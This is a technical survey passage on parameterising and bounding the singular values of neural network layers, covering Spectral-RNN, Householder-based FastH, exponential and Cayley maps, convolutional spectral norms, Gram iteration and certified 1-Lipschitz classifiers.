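Zhang and colleagues called their recurrent network Spectral-RNN. Its matrix is

W = H(uₙ) H(uₙ₋₁) … Σ … H(vₙ₋₁) H(vₙ),

with m₁ reflections to the left of Σ and m₂ to the right. The subscript gives the number of entries in each vector before padding. A sigmoid keeps the singular values within r of a centre, which they usually set to 1.

To compute Wh, the program applies the reflections of V one at a time, starting with vₙ, then multiplies each coordinate by its singular value, and finally applies the reflections of U, ending with uₙ.

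Training sends the error signal back through the same reflections in the opposite order. Suppose that a reflection with vector v turns h into Hh, and that g is the gradient of the loss with respect to Hh. Then

gradient for h = g − 2(vᵀg/‖v‖²)v

gradient for v = −(2/‖v‖²) · [(vᵀh)g + (vᵀg)h − 2((vᵀh)(vᵀg)/‖v‖²)v].

Each formula uses only inner products and vector sums, so no step takes cubic time. The table gives the leading terms of the operation counts for one time step and one sequence.

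| Network | Forward | Backward | Total with all reflections | Total for n = 128 and 32 reflections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain W | 2n² | 3n² | 5n² | 81,920 |
| Orthogonal W, m reflections | 4nm − m² | 7nm − 2m² | 8n² | 41,984 |
| Spectral-RNN, m₁ + m₂ reflections | 4n(m₁ + m₂) − 2m₁² − 2m₂² | 6n(m₁ + m₂) − 1.5m₁² − 1.5m₂² | 13n² | 39,168 |

Spectral-RNN needs 2.6 times as many operations as a plain network when it uses all 2n reflections, and saves operations only when it uses few.

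Householder reflections can also require a lot of memory, because the backward pass needs the intermediate vector before each reflection at every time step. For 256 units, 256 reflections and a sequence of 784 steps, Mhammedi and colleagues' method would store about 51 million numbers, compared with about 200,000 for the hidden states alone. They suggest recomputing the vectors during the backward pass instead, which takes more operations.

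### Using fewer reflections

With m₁ = m₂ = n, the form covers every n×n matrix. Zhang and colleagues also proved that m₁ + m₂ ≥ n is enough to cover every orthogonal matrix. The singular values of an orthogonal matrix are all 1, so Σ is the identity and W is a single product of reflections, and it doesn't matter which reflections belong to U and which to V.

A non-square matrix needs only twice as many reflections as its smaller dimension. For a layer that turns 512 features into 10 scores, U needs ten vectors of at most 10 entries each, and V needs ten of at most 512. With the ten singular values, that makes 5,140 stored numbers. W has 5,120 entries, and the 20 extra numbers are the lengths of the vectors, which don't affect the reflections.

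Zhang and colleagues' best digit classifier used 16 reflections on each side for 128 hidden units. Its recurrent matrix W had 3,984 trained numbers instead of 16,384, which restricts W severely. A reflection changes only one direction, so U and V each differ from the identity by a matrix of rank at most 16, and W differs from the diagonal matrix Σ by a matrix of rank at most 32. On a subspace of at least 96 of the 128 dimensions, W therefore acts exactly as Σ does, multiplying each hidden unit by a number near 1. This suits tasks that mostly require the network to remember, but it limits how the units can mix at each step. They left the effect of the number of reflections as an open question.

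### Gradients and error on new data

As in Vorontsov and colleagues' network, keeping the singular values between 1 − ε and 1 + ε limits growth over t steps to a factor of (1 + ε)ᵗ. *Stabilizing Gradients for Deep Neural Networks* (Dhillon, 2018), a set of slides from a talk on Spectral-RNN, adds that a change in the first hidden state keeps at least (s(1 − ε))ᵗ of its size, where s is the smallest slope of the nonlinear function. This lower limit is very small for leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant. If the constant is 0.1, the limit after 100 steps is below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. This range therefore limits exploding gradients but doesn't rule out vanishing ones, although in the experiments the gradients at the first step stayed stable.

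Zhang and colleagues also bounded how much worse the network can do on new data than on its training data. Let M be the number of training sequences, T their length, b the greatest length of an input vector, and N the largest of the input, hidden and output sizes. E is the matrix that feeds in the inputs and F the one that produces the scores. With 95% probability over the choice of training data, the error rate on new data is at most the share of training examples whose margin is below a chosen γ, plus a constant times √((G + ln(20M))/M), where

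G = (b²T⁴N ln N / γ²) · (‖W‖² + ‖E‖² + ‖F‖²) · max(‖W‖₂²ᵀ⁻², 1) · max(‖E‖₂², 1) · max(‖F‖₂², 1).

The norms in the sum are Frobenius norms, and the 2T − 2 on the spectral norm of W is an exponent. After the square root, the bound grows like ‖W‖₂ᵀ⁻¹, so capping the largest singular value at 1 + r limits this factor to (1 + r)ᵀ⁻¹.

The bound is much too loose to predict the error of any network in their experiments. With 784 steps, 128 hidden units, 60,000 training images, b = γ = 1 and all three spectral norms equal to 1, the added term is more than 700,000 before it is multiplied by the unspecified constant, while an error rate can't exceed 1.

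The generalization bound also doesn't favor a band around 1 over smaller singular values. Lowering the spectral norm below 1 doesn't increase the exponential factor, and it reduces the Frobenius norm. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that shrinking all the matrices to zero would close the generalization gap, because the network would then give the same output for every input. They describe the band as a compromise between a small gap and a network that can still fit its data.

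### Results for Spectral-RNN

On the adding task with 300 steps, only Spectral-RNN and Mhammedi and colleagues' orthogonal network learned, within a reasonable number of training iterations, to do better than always answering 1. On the copy task, Spectral-RNN did best at every delay tested, while the LSTM did no better than guessing at long delays.

Spectral-RNN reached 97.7% accuracy on handwritten digits read one pixel at a time, with 128 units and about 6,000 parameters. (The figure is 97.6% in the text of a March 2018 preprint, but 97.7% in its table and in the published paper.) The orthogonal network reached 97.2% with 256 units and about 11,000 parameters, and an LSTM reached 97.3% with 128 units and about 64,000 parameters.

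The small parameter count is impressive, but the ranking is less certain. Zhang and colleagues chose the best result from a search over learning rates, decay rates and batch sizes, and they copied the other networks' scores from earlier papers. The lead over the LSTM is 40 images out of 10,000, and training choices can change a score by far more than that. An LSTM of the same size reached only 81.9% in Lezcano-Casado and Martínez-Rubio's experiments.

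For text, they trained networks to predict the next word in the Penn Treebank and measured perplexity, which is lower for better predictions. A perplexity of 130 means the network is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 130 equally likely words.

| Network | Layers | Units per layer | Parameters reported | Training perplexity | Test perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
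| Plain recurrent | 1 | 128 | 16,000 | 68.1 | 144.7 |
| LSTM | 1 | 128 | 64,000 | 69.1 | 130.7 |
| Spectral-RNN | 1 | 512 | 31,000 | 65.4 | 130.2 |
| Plain recurrent | 2 | 128 | 32,000 | 62.6 | 142.5 |
| LSTM | 2 | 128 | 128,000 | 26.1 | 122.7 |
| Spectral-RNN | 2 | 512 | 63,000 | 36.0 | 121.3 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that Spectral-RNN beats the LSTM with about half the parameters. But the reported parameter counts seem to cover only the recurrent matrices. The plain network's count of 16,000, for example, is about 128². The vocabulary has 10,000 words, so the output matrix alone has about 5.1 million entries with 512 units and 1.3 million with 128. With all parameters counted, Spectral-RNN was probably several times larger than the LSTM. Still, the two-layer result suggests less overfitting, since Spectral-RNN fitted the training text less closely but predicted the test text slightly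 better.

They also trained feedforward networks of 30 to 100 layers, with 128 units per layer, on the same digits. Plain networks stopped working at about 35 layers and residual ones at about 70, while both kinds kept working when their matrices were in SVD form. This shows that the SVD form makes very deep networks easier to train, but the limit on the singular values may not be the reason. Networks in SVD form can also start with all their singular values near 1, and an orthogonal start accounted for most of the gain in Vorontsov and colleagues' digit experiments. The residual networks were also a weak baseline, since Jia had trained a 68-layer residual network without trouble.

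The fairest comparison between keeping the singular values in a band and strict orthogonality is in an appendix, on 21 time series classification datasets. Both networks had 32 units and 16 reflections in total. Spectral-RNN, which used the band, was more accurate on 14 datasets, tied on five and less accurate on two. These results somewhat favour letting the singular values vary, but the differences were often small, several test sets had fewer than 100 examples, and Spectral-RNN had 424 more parameters.

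### FastH: applying reflections in groups

Reflections run slower on graphics processors (GPUs) than operation counts suggest. GPUs are fast because thousands of cores work at once, but each reflection has to wait for the result of the previous one. If a GPU with 4,000 cores computes an inner product of two vectors with 100 entries, 3,900 cores are idle, as *What if Neural Networks had SVDs?* explains. Zhang and colleagues also proposed a parallel algorithm, but it takes cubic time, which is no better than computing an SVD.

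The paper's algorithm, FastH, combines several reflections into one matrix multiplication. Take two vectors v₁ and v₂ of length 1. Multiplying out their reflections gives

H₁H₂ = I − 2v₁v₁ᵀ − 2(H₁v₂)v₂ᵀ.

This equals I − 2WYᵀ, where Y has the columns v₁ and v₂, and W has the columns v₁ and H₁v₂. (The name W is conventional here and doesn't refer to the layer's weight matrix.) Adding a third reflection adds the column v₃ to Y and H₁H₂v₃ to W, and so on. The result is exact, and the method dates from 1987.

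For a layer of width d and a batch of m inputs, stored as the columns of a matrix X, FastH works in two steps:

1. It splits the d reflections into d/m groups of m and computes W and Y for all the groups at the same time.
2. It applies the groups one after another, replacing X with X − 2W(YᵀX) each time.

The total work is still on the order of d²m, as it is when applying one reflection at a time, but the number of sequential steps falls from about d to about d/m + m. For d = 768 and m = 32, that is 56 steps instead of 768. The group size doesn't have to equal the batch size, and groups of about √d reflections give the fewest sequential steps.

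The backward pass sends the gradient through the groups in order, then computes the gradients for all the Householder vectors in parallel. It doesn't store the intermediate vectors inside a group. Since a reflection is its own inverse, the program recovers each one by applying the reflection to the next, which reduces the memory problem described above.

The researchers timed one gradient step for a single orthogonal matrix on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti, with 32 inputs per batch and widths from 64 to 3,072. FastH was up to 27.1 times as fast as the sequential algorithm and up to 6.2 times as fast as the parallel one. The sequential code crashed at widths above 448, but FastH was faster at a width of 3,072 than that code was at 448. Some of the speedup may come from better software, because the researchers wrote FastH in CUDA, NVIDIA's language for programming GPUs, after finding Python too slow.

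FastH was also faster than the matrix exponential and the Cayley map at every width above 64. The small batch favours FastH in this comparison, though, because FastH's running time grows with the batch size, while the exponential and Cayley maps compute the orthogonal matrix once per batch.

### The matrix exponential and the Cayley map

Both maps start from a skew-symmetric matrix A. The exponential map gives exp(A), and the Cayley map gives (I + A/2)(I − A/2)⁻¹, which approximates exp(A) when A is small. The Cayley map needs only one linear solve, but it can't produce a matrix with eigenvalue −1.

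In two dimensions, let A = [[0, −a], [a, 0]]. The exponential of A rotates the plane by the angle a, so a half-turn needs a = π. The Cayley map rotates it by 2 arctan(a/2), so a rotation of 170° needs a ≈ 23, one of 179° needs a ≈ 229, and no finite a gives a half-turn. Near a half-turn, large changes in a hardly change the Cayley map's output, so training slows down.

The exponential can produce every rotation in any number of dimensions. Different matrices A can give the same rotation, but Lezcano-Casado and Martínez-Rubio proved that the map is one-to-one on a region around zero that covers almost all rotations. They also proved that it adds no new minima or saddle points to the training problem within this region. In their experiments, training never left the region. According to the FastH paper, no one had yet proved a similar guarantee for Householder products.

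Only the network with the exponential fully learned the copy task at a delay of 2,000, and Helfrich and colleagues' Cayley network trained unstably. On digits, with 512 units, the exponential network led the Cayley network by only 0.5 percentage points on ordered pixels and 0.1 on shuffled ones. The exponential's advantage therefore seems to be in stable training rather than in what the trained network can do.

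To compute exp(A) accurately, a program halves A repeatedly until it is small, approximates the exponential of the small matrix with a ratio of two polynomials, and squares the result as many times as it halved A. The gradient requires the exponential of a matrix with twice as many rows and columns. Both steps take time proportional to n³ for an n × n matrix, but they run only once per batch. For a recurrent network with n = 512 units that processes B = 128 sequences of T = 784 pixels, n³ is about 0.5% of the BTn² operations needed to process the sequences. Lezcano-Casado and Martínez-Rubio noticed no slowdown at this width compared with an unconstrained network. In a feedforward layer of the same width with 128 examples per batch, n³ would be four times the Bn² operations needed to process the batch.

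### Software

The neural network library PyTorch has a built-in function that makes a weight matrix orthogonal using the matrix exponential, the Cayley map or Householder reflections. By default, it uses the exponential for square matrices and Householder reflections for others. According to the documentation, the exponential and Cayley options often converge faster than Householder reflections but take longer to compute for very thin or very wide matrices.

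*SPD Learn* (2026), which presents a library for decoding brain signals, explains the difference in speed. For a matrix with n rows and m orthonormal columns, the exponential and Cayley options first build a full n×n orthogonal matrix, while the Householder option needs only m vectors. In a layer that turns 512 features into 10 scores, V is 512×10, so the exponential option exponentiates a 512×512 matrix, while the Householder option multiplies ten reflections.

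PyTorch's function supplies only the orthogonal factors, so the user has to add the singular values and limit them. The GeoTorch library can also limit the singular values. Its *Orthogonal Constraints* lists "Almost Orthogonal Matrices", whose singular values stay within a chosen distance of 1. *Geometric Optimisation on Manifolds with Applications to Deep Learning* (Lezcano-Casado, 2022) describes GeoTorch as adding such constraints with one extra line of code.

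Rounding errors in these libraries are too small to matter for the bound. For a 40×20 matrix in PyTorch's documentation, the Frobenius norm of QᵀQ − I is about 5 × 10⁻⁷. GeoTorch's *Constraints API* shows an error of about 2 × 10⁻⁵ for a related constraint. Even if both factors in each of fifty layers had the larger error, the combined bound would rise by only about 0.1%.

### Faster methods since 2020

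*One Reflection Suffice* (Mathiasen, 2020) replaces the product of reflections with a single reflection whose vector depends on the input x. This works because an orthogonal matrix U preserves the length of x, so the reflection defined by x − Ux maps x to Ux. With this method, networks with orthogonal matrices trained two to six times faster.

But a layer of this type isn't automatically 1-Lipschitz. For example, a layer that reflects each x = (x₁, x₂) using the vector (x₁, 2x₂) preserves the length of every input, yet it sends (1, 0) to (−1, 0) and (1, 0.01) to approximately (−1, −0.03). The outputs are three times as far apart as the inputs, so the robustness certificate would be wrong. The bound holds only if the vector depends on x in a way that makes the whole map orthogonal.

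*A Lightweight and Gradient-Stable Neural Layer* (2021) uses one ordinary reflection per layer, adds a bias and takes the absolute value of each coordinate. The layer is 1-Lipschitz because taking absolute values never moves two numbers further apart, and all its singular values are 1. For width d, it has only 2d trained parameters and takes time proportional to d.

*HOFT* (2025) fine-tunes pretrained models, including large language models, with products of Householder reflections. Mhammedi and colleagues had already written such a product as I − UT⁻¹Uᵀ, where the columns of U are the reflection vectors and T is a small triangular matrix. *HOFT* approximates the inverse in a formula of this type, so its matrices are only nearly orthogonal.

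*Reparameterized LLM Training via Orthogonal Equivalence Transformation* (2025) does the same with the Cayley map. It writes the map as (I + Q)(I − Q)⁻¹, where Q is skew-symmetric, and replaces the inverse with the first terms of the series I + Q + Q² + …. The series converges only if the spectral norm of Q is below 1, which limits the rotations to less than 90°. *POET-X* (2026), a faster version, stops at Q³ and stores only the upper triangle of each Q, which halves the method's added memory.

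Stopping the series at Q³ preserves an upper bound on the norm. The truncated product equals the exact orthogonal matrix times I − Q⁴. The eigenvalues of Q come in pairs ±iq, so the truncated product has singular values 1 − q⁴, which never exceed 1 while the series converges. For a rotation of 53° (q = 0.5), the truncated map shrinks vectors by about 6%. If U and V both came from this map, W would still satisfy its upper limit, but its singular values could fall below a lower limit. Stopping at Q² would give singular values of √(1 + q⁶), slightly above 1, and would break the upper limit.

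## 2018 to 2022: convolutional layers

Most image classifiers consist largely of convolutional layers, which don't multiply their input by an ordinary weight matrix. The input to such a layer is a stack of n×n grids of numbers called *channels*. A colour photograph, for example, has three. To compute one output channel at one position, the layer takes the k×k window around that position in every input channel, multiplies each number by a trained weight and adds up the results. Each output channel has its own weights, and the layer reuses them at every position. The weights for all output channels together form the layer's *kernel*.

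A convolution is linear, so it has a matrix with singular values, but the matrix is very large. *Fantastic Four* (Singla and Feizi, 2019) gives the example of a 7×7 kernel that turns three channels of a 224×224 image into 64. The kernel has 9,408 weights, while the matrix has 802,816 rows and 150,528 columns, filled with zeros and copies of those weights. Training this matrix in the form UΣVᵀ is impractical, since V alone would have about 23 billion entries. Changing the singular values freely would also produce matrices that no small kernel can represent.

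### The norm of the reshaped kernel

A common shortcut is to write the kernel as a matrix T with one row per output channel and one column per weight in the window, and limit the norm of T. In the example above, T is only 64×147. Spectral normalisation and Jia's clipping both use this shortcut.

T turns one window into the outputs at one position, so its norm limits the stretching of single windows. But windows overlap, and each input number can affect k² positions. Let x_p be the window at position p. The squared length of the whole output is the sum of ‖Tx_p‖² over all positions, which is at most ‖T‖₂² times the sum of ‖x_p‖². Since each input number appears in at most k² windows, that last sum is at most k²‖x‖². Therefore

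‖T‖₂ ≤ norm of the convolution ≤ k · ‖T‖₂.

The lower limit holds because an input can be zero outside a single window, and T can stretch that window by ‖T‖₂. Singla and Feizi proved the upper limit, along with matching limits for three other ways of reshaping the kernel.

A 3×3 kernel with one channel and every weight equal to 1/3 reaches the upper limit. T is then a row of nine entries of 1/3, which has norm 1. If all the pixels of an image have the same value, each output is 9 × 1/3 = 3 times that value (ignoring the edges), so the convolution has norm 3. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) proves that the norm of a one-channel convolution is the sum of its weights if they are all positive and windows at the edge wrap around to the opposite side. Ten such layers could stretch an input by a factor of 59,049, although every reshaped kernel has norm 1.

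The gap is also large in trained networks. Singla and Feizi calculated both norms for 17 layers of a ResNet-18 classifier trained on ImageNet. In every layer, the norm of the convolution was between 1.6 and 3.9 times the norm of T. Their bound, the smallest of the four upper limits, was at most 1.6 times the norm of the convolution in all layers except the first, where it was 1.8 times. Using the bound as a penalty added only about 10% to the training time.

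### One small matrix per frequency

Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2018), in *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*, showed how to calculate all the singular values exactly when windows wrap around the edges. Such a layer treats every position alike, so if the input is a wave, the output is a wave of the same frequency with a different strength and phase. With several channels, waves of the same frequency mix across channels, but waves of different frequencies never mix. The calculation has three steps:

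1. Pad the kernel with zeros until it is as large as the image, n×n.
2. Take the two-dimensional Fourier transform of the kernel for each pair of input and output channels. This gives one small complex matrix for each of the n² frequencies, with a row per output channel and a column per input channel.
3. Compute the SVD of each small matrix. Their singular values together are the singular values of the layer.

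This works because the Fourier transform, suitably scaled, is a complex orthogonal matrix and so preserves lengths.

For example, the one-dimensional kernel (0.5, 0.5) averages neighbouring numbers on a ring of four. It leaves a constant input unchanged, turns the alternating input (1, −1, 1, −1) into zero, and multiplies the two frequencies in between by factors of size 0.707. The convolution's singular values are therefore 1, 0.707, 0.707 and 0, while the reshaped kernel has only one, 0.707.

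With m input and m output channels, the calculation takes on the order of n²m²(m + log n) operations, compared with n⁶m³ for an SVD of the full matrix. But applying the convolution to one image takes only n²m²k² operations with a k×k kernel, so with 512 channels and a 3×3 kernel, finding the singular values takes over 50 times as many.

### Clipping and cutting back

A designer could give every frequency its own UΣVᵀ and limit each Σ. As Brau and colleagues explain, any parameterisation of a matrix extends to convolutions in this way, and some of the orthogonal convolutions in certified classifiers use this method. But the resulting kernel is generally as large as the image. An ordinary convolution would then be far too slow, so the layer has to multiply between a Fourier transform and an inverse transform, even after training.

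Sedghi and colleagues kept the small kernel and clipped its singular values every 100 training steps. Clipping also makes the kernel as large as the image. With a limit of 0.8, only the constant wave in the ring example exceeds the limit, so clipping lowers its singular value from 1 to 0.8. This subtracts 0.05 from the kernel at every position on the ring, because a constant wave covers the whole ring. The kernel becomes

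(0.45, 0.45, −0.05, −0.05).

Sedghi and colleagues then set every weight outside the original window to zero. In the example, that leaves (0.45, 0.45), whose norm of 0.9 is above the limit of 0.8. A second round of clipping and cutting gives 0.85 and a third 0.825, so the excess halves each time but never reaches zero. Repeated indefinitely, the two steps converge to a small kernel within the limit. Sedghi and colleagues did only one round at a time, because it often brought the norm close enough and the next round started from there. The norm can therefore exceed the limit just after a clip as well as between clips. Dividing the cut-back kernel by 0.9/0.8 would restore the limit in the example, but would shrink every singular value.

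*Spectrum Extraction and Clipping for Implicitly Linear Layers* (2024) points out that a small kernel has too few weights for a convolution's spectrum to be changed arbitrarily, although researchers had assumed it could be. On a ring, the kernel (a, b) has all its singular values equal only if a or b is zero, in which case the layer just shifts and rescales its input. The paper instead presents an iterative method that clips the spectral norm exactly to a chosen value.

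Clipping improved the accuracy of Sedghi and colleagues' 32-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. The test error was 6.2% without clipping, 5.5% with a limit of 1 and 5.3% with a limit of 0.5, but a limit of 0.1 raised it to 6.7%. Clipping the reshaped kernel at 0.2 matched the best result, so the exact calculation matters mainly for guarantees.

### Spectral tensor trains

*Spectral Tensor Train Parameterization of Deep Learning Layers* keeps the form UΣVᵀ for the reshaped kernel T and reduces the number of parameters in U and V. It first limits the rank of T to r, so U and V each have r columns and Σ holds r singular values. For a 3×3 kernel with 512 input and 512 output channels, T is 512×4,608 and has about 2.36 million entries. With r = 64, the SVD form has 323,584 free parameters, about 14% as many.

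A *tensor train* compresses U and V further by computing their rows from a chain of small matrices:

1. Factor the number of rows, for example 512 = 2 × 2 × … × 2. The row number i then becomes a list of nine binary digits, i₁ to i₉.
2. For each digit position, store two small matrices, one to use if the digit is 0 and one if it is 1.
3. Compute row i of U as the product A₁[i₁] A₂[i₂] … A₉[i₉], where Aₖ[iₖ] is the matrix stored for digit k. The first matrix has one row and the last has r columns.

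U has orthonormal columns if, at each digit position, the two matrices stacked together have orthonormal columns. UᵀU is a sum over all the rows of U, and summing over the first digit gives A₁[0]ᵀA₁[0] + A₁[1]ᵀA₁[1] = I, which removes the first pair of matrices from the product. Each later digit does the same, leaving UᵀU = I. The program builds every stacked matrix from Householder reflections, so U and V stay orthonormal throughout training. In the example with 512 channels, this parametrization uses about 2% as many numbers as T has entries.

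The researchers tested this on GANs by parameterising only the discriminator, with r = 64. These are the results on STL-10, averaged over three runs, where a higher inception score is better:

| Discriminator | Parameters | Inception score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spectral normalisation | 100% | 8.38 ± 0.11 |
| SVD form, all singular values 1 | 14.2% | 8.49 ± 0.12 |
| SVD form, trained singular values | 14.5% | 8.71 ± 0.04 |
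| Tensor train, all singular values 1 | 3.2% | 8.59 ± 0.11 |
| Tensor train, trained singular values | 3.5% | 8.64 ± 0.07 |

The compression did not reduce quality here. Training the singular values helped the SVD form, but its effect on the tensor train was within the noise. On CIFAR-10, all five scores were between 7.85 and 7.99.

The researchers also trained a 28-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10. The plain SVD form matched the uncompressed network at moderate compression. Tensor trains did better at extreme compression, leading by about 10 percentage points when the network kept 1% of its parameters.

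None of this bounds the convolutions, because the limit applies to T. The paper acknowledges that a convolution's norm can be larger than the norm of T, but cites evidence that this is uncommon. In Singla and Feizi's measurements, however, the convolution's norm was larger in all 17 layers. Limiting the singular values of T to 1/3 would guarantee a norm of at most 1 for a 3×3 convolution. But the ratios in Singla and Feizi's 3×3 layers suggest that the actual norms would then be between about 0.55 and 0.9, so a deep network would shrink its signals much more than necessary.

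### Factoring the kernel around a small core

Senderovich, Bulatova and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Practical Control of Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*, found a factorisation that exposes the singular values of the convolution itself. They replaced each layer with three convolutions in a row, with no nonlinear function between them:

1. A 1×1 convolution reduces the input channels to r channels.
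2. A k×k convolution, the *core*, turns these r channels into r new ones.
3. Another 1×1 convolution expands the result to the full number of output channels.

A 1×1 convolution multiplies the channels at each position by the same matrix. Let Bᵀ be the matrix of the first step and A the matrix of the third, and let C be the core's small matrix at some frequency. The whole layer's matrix at that frequency is ACBᵀ. If A and B have orthonormal columns and C has the SVD PΣQ*, where Q* is the complex version of a transpose, then

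ACBᵀ = (AP) Σ (BQ)*.

AP and BQ also have orthonormal columns, so this is an SVD with the same Σ. The layer therefore has the same nonzero singular values as the core.

The three-step form can represent the same layers whether or not A and B are required to be orthonormal. If A is not orthonormal, the program can replace it with the orthonormal factor of its QR factorisation and multiply the triangular factor into the core. The only restriction is the number of core channels, r.

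With r equal to half the number of channels, finding the singular values is up to eight times faster and uses a quarter of the memory. Senderovich and colleagues also extended the Fourier calculation to *strided* layers, which move the window s pixels at a time and are common in classifiers. A stride of s reduces the number of frequencies to (n/s)² but makes each small matrix s² times larger.

They tested the method on a wide 16-layer residual network for CIFAR-10, clipping the singular values every 100 steps. The accuracy under attack in this table was measured with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, and is not certified. The speedup applies only to the clipping.

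| Limit | Core channels | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Clipping speedup | Reduction in parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | no factoring | 95.52% | 54.22% | | |
| 1 | no factoring | 95.27% | 53.27% | 1.0× | 1.0× |
| 1 | 256 | 95.12% | 51.94% | 3.3× | 2.4× |
| 2 | no factoring | 95.99% | 55.77% | 1.0× | 1.0× |
| 2 | 256 | 95.73% | 55.83% | 3.3× | 2.4× |
| 2 | 192 | 95.45% | 55.45% | 4.1× | 3.6× |

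Factoring kept nearly all of the benefit of clipping at 2, while clipping at 1 did worse than no clipping. Clipping remained slow even with the speedup. Clipping the whole unfactored network took 6.2 minutes, while dividing each layer by a power-iteration estimate took 0.6 seconds. Senderovich and colleagues cut each clipped kernel back to its original size, so the limit was approximate, and the network's residual connections and batch normalisation had no limit.

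Senderovich and colleagues also applied the factoring to a network that is 1-Lipschitz by design, using an orthogonal convolution as the core. With 20 layers and 256 core channels, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 76.3% to 78.4%, and certified robust accuracy at a radius of 36/255 rose from 61.4% to 65.6%. Only a penalty kept A and B nearly orthonormal, so the certificates are valid only if they account for the remaining departure from orthonormality. They observed that a weaker penalty can push the network's Lipschitz constant above 1 while improving the scores. They estimated the constant to be below 1 for the reported networks, but they used attacks, which can miss the worst case.

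### Upper bounds that hold at every step

Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, proposed an alternative to power iteration that approaches the norm from above instead of from below. *Gram iteration* repeatedly replaces W with WᵀW, which squares every singular value, then takes the Frobenius norm and undoes the squaring with a root. After t rounds the estimate is

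(σ₁^q + σ₂^q + …)^(1/q), with q = 2^(t+1).

The sum includes the largest singular value and no negative terms, so the estimate is never too low. It also converges quickly, because the largest term soon dominates the sum. For the matrix with singular values 2 and 1.9, it gives 2.321 after one round, 2.046 after three and 2.001 after five. Power iteration was still 1% too low after ten rounds.

For a convolution, the program runs Gram iteration on the small matrix at each frequency and takes the largest result. Delattre and colleagues bounded the Lipschitz constant of a trained ResNet-18 this way in 0.039 seconds. The exact method of Sedghi and colleagues took 185 seconds and gave the same bound. Singla and Feizi's bound was about 60 times larger, because small overestimates multiply across layers. For one layer, however, their value was too low, at 2.03 compared with a reference value of 2.05.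 Their formula is a proven upper limit, but it was computed with power iteration, which can underestimate.

The Fourier calculation also assumes that windows wrap around the edges, while most networks fill the missing positions with zeros. This can make the calculated norm too small. For example, the kernel (0.5, −0.5) on three numbers has norm 0.866 with wrap-around but 0.901 with zeros, so a certificate based on the first number would be wrong. *Asymptotic Singular Value Distribution of Linear Convolutional Layers* (2020) adjusts the wrap-around values to approximate the zero-padded ones, but the adjusted values aren't guaranteed upper bounds.

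Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen (2024), in *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings*, proved a correction that makes the wrap-around bound valid for zero padding. For a 3×3 kernel after three rounds of Gram iteration, the correction raises the bound by 0.5% on a 224×224 input and 4.4% on a 32×32 input. Over fifty layers, the 4.4% correction would compound to a factor of almost 9. Their second method avoids the correction by repeatedly convolving the kernel with itself, and its bound converges to the true zero-padded norm.

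They also used Gram iteration to build a layer that is 1-Lipschitz for any weights, without separate factors U and V. The program multiplies W by a diagonal matrix computed from the Gram iterates, which keeps the norm at or below 1. On CIFAR-10, a network of these layers had a certified robust accuracy of 63.5% at a radius of 0.141, compared with 62.8% for the same network with an older, looser rescaling.

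Gram iteration could also turn Senderovich and colleagues' factorisation into a strict parameterisation. If A and B came from an exact construction such as Householder reflections, and the core were divided at every step by Gram iteration's upper bound on its norm, the convolution's norm could never exceed 1. The other singular values could then vary as far as a small kernel allows. Neither group tested this combination.

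## 2019 to 2026: certified classifiers, and whether singular values should all equal one

Most researchers who build image classifiers with certified radii fix all the singular values at 1, or use layers whose singular values end up close to 1, rather than only training them to stay below a limit. They do this because a network that uses less sensitivity than the limit allows gets a smaller certificate.

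A classifier with two labels can use a single score f, whose sign decides the label. If f is 1-Lipschitz, the certified radius at an input x is |f(x)|. The score is zero on the decision boundary and changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, so |f(x)| can't exceed the distance from x to the boundary. Brau and colleagues note that |f(x)| equals this distance near the boundary if the gradient of f has length 1 there. If the gradient has length 0.5 instead, the certificate covers at most half of the distance.

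### Where the gradient loses length

To compute the gradient of f, the backward pass starts from the last weight matrix, which has a single row here. At each earlier layer, it sets the entries for inactive ReLU units to zero and multiplies by the transposed weight matrix, as in a recurrent network. When the weight matrices have norms of at most 1, the gradient has length 1 only if neither step shortens the vector at any layer.

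Multiplying by the weight matrix and switching off units both usually shorten the vector. Even if every singular value is 1, only about 3% of the vector's length remains after ten layers when the switched-off units hold half of its squared length at each layer.

Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2019), in *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation*, argued that a good 1-Lipschitz network needs *gradient norm preservation*, meaning that no layer shortens the backward vector. They showed that ReLU networks with bounded matrices can do this only if they compute a linear function. The simplest function that such networks can't represent is |x|.

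Consider a network with one input, one hidden layer and one output:

f(x) = a₁ReLU(w₁x + b₁) + … + aₙReLU(wₙx + bₙ) + c.

If both weight matrices have norm at most 1, the vectors a and w have length at most 1. The slope of f at any point is the sum of aᵢwᵢ over the units that are switched on. For f to equal |x|, its slope must change from −1 to 1, a difference of 2. Units that are on at both points cancel in the difference, so the difference is at most the sum of all |aᵢwᵢ|, which is at most 1 by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Such a network can compute |x|/2 but not |x|.

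The general theorem covers networks of any depth whose activation function acts on each unit separately, never decreases and is 1-Lipschitz. If the gradient of such a network has length 1 at almost every input, the network is linear.

### GroupSort

Anil and colleagues replaced ReLU with *GroupSort*, which divides a layer's units into groups and sorts the values within each group. With groups of two, it turns (3, 5) into (5, 3) and leaves (5, 3) unchanged. Sorting only reorders numbers, so it preserves the length of the vector in the forward pass and of the gradient in the backward pass.

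A network with GroupSort can compute |x| in three steps. The first matrix turns x into (x, −x)/√2, sorting gives (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and multiplying by the last matrix, (1, −1)/√2, gives |x|. Both matrices have norm 1.

They also proved that GroupSort networks with bounded matrices can approximate any scalar 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded region as closely as desired. For the layers after the first, the bound is on the largest sum of absolute values in any row, not on the spectral norm, so the theorem does not directly cover networks of orthogonal matrices.

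### When orthonormal matrices lose nothing

Another of their theorems is the main theoretical argument for fixing every singular value at 1. It applies to a network with a single output whose weight matrices all have spectral norm at most 1 and whose gradient has length 1 at almost every input. Each weight matrix in such a network can be replaced with one whose singular values all equal 1, without changing the function.

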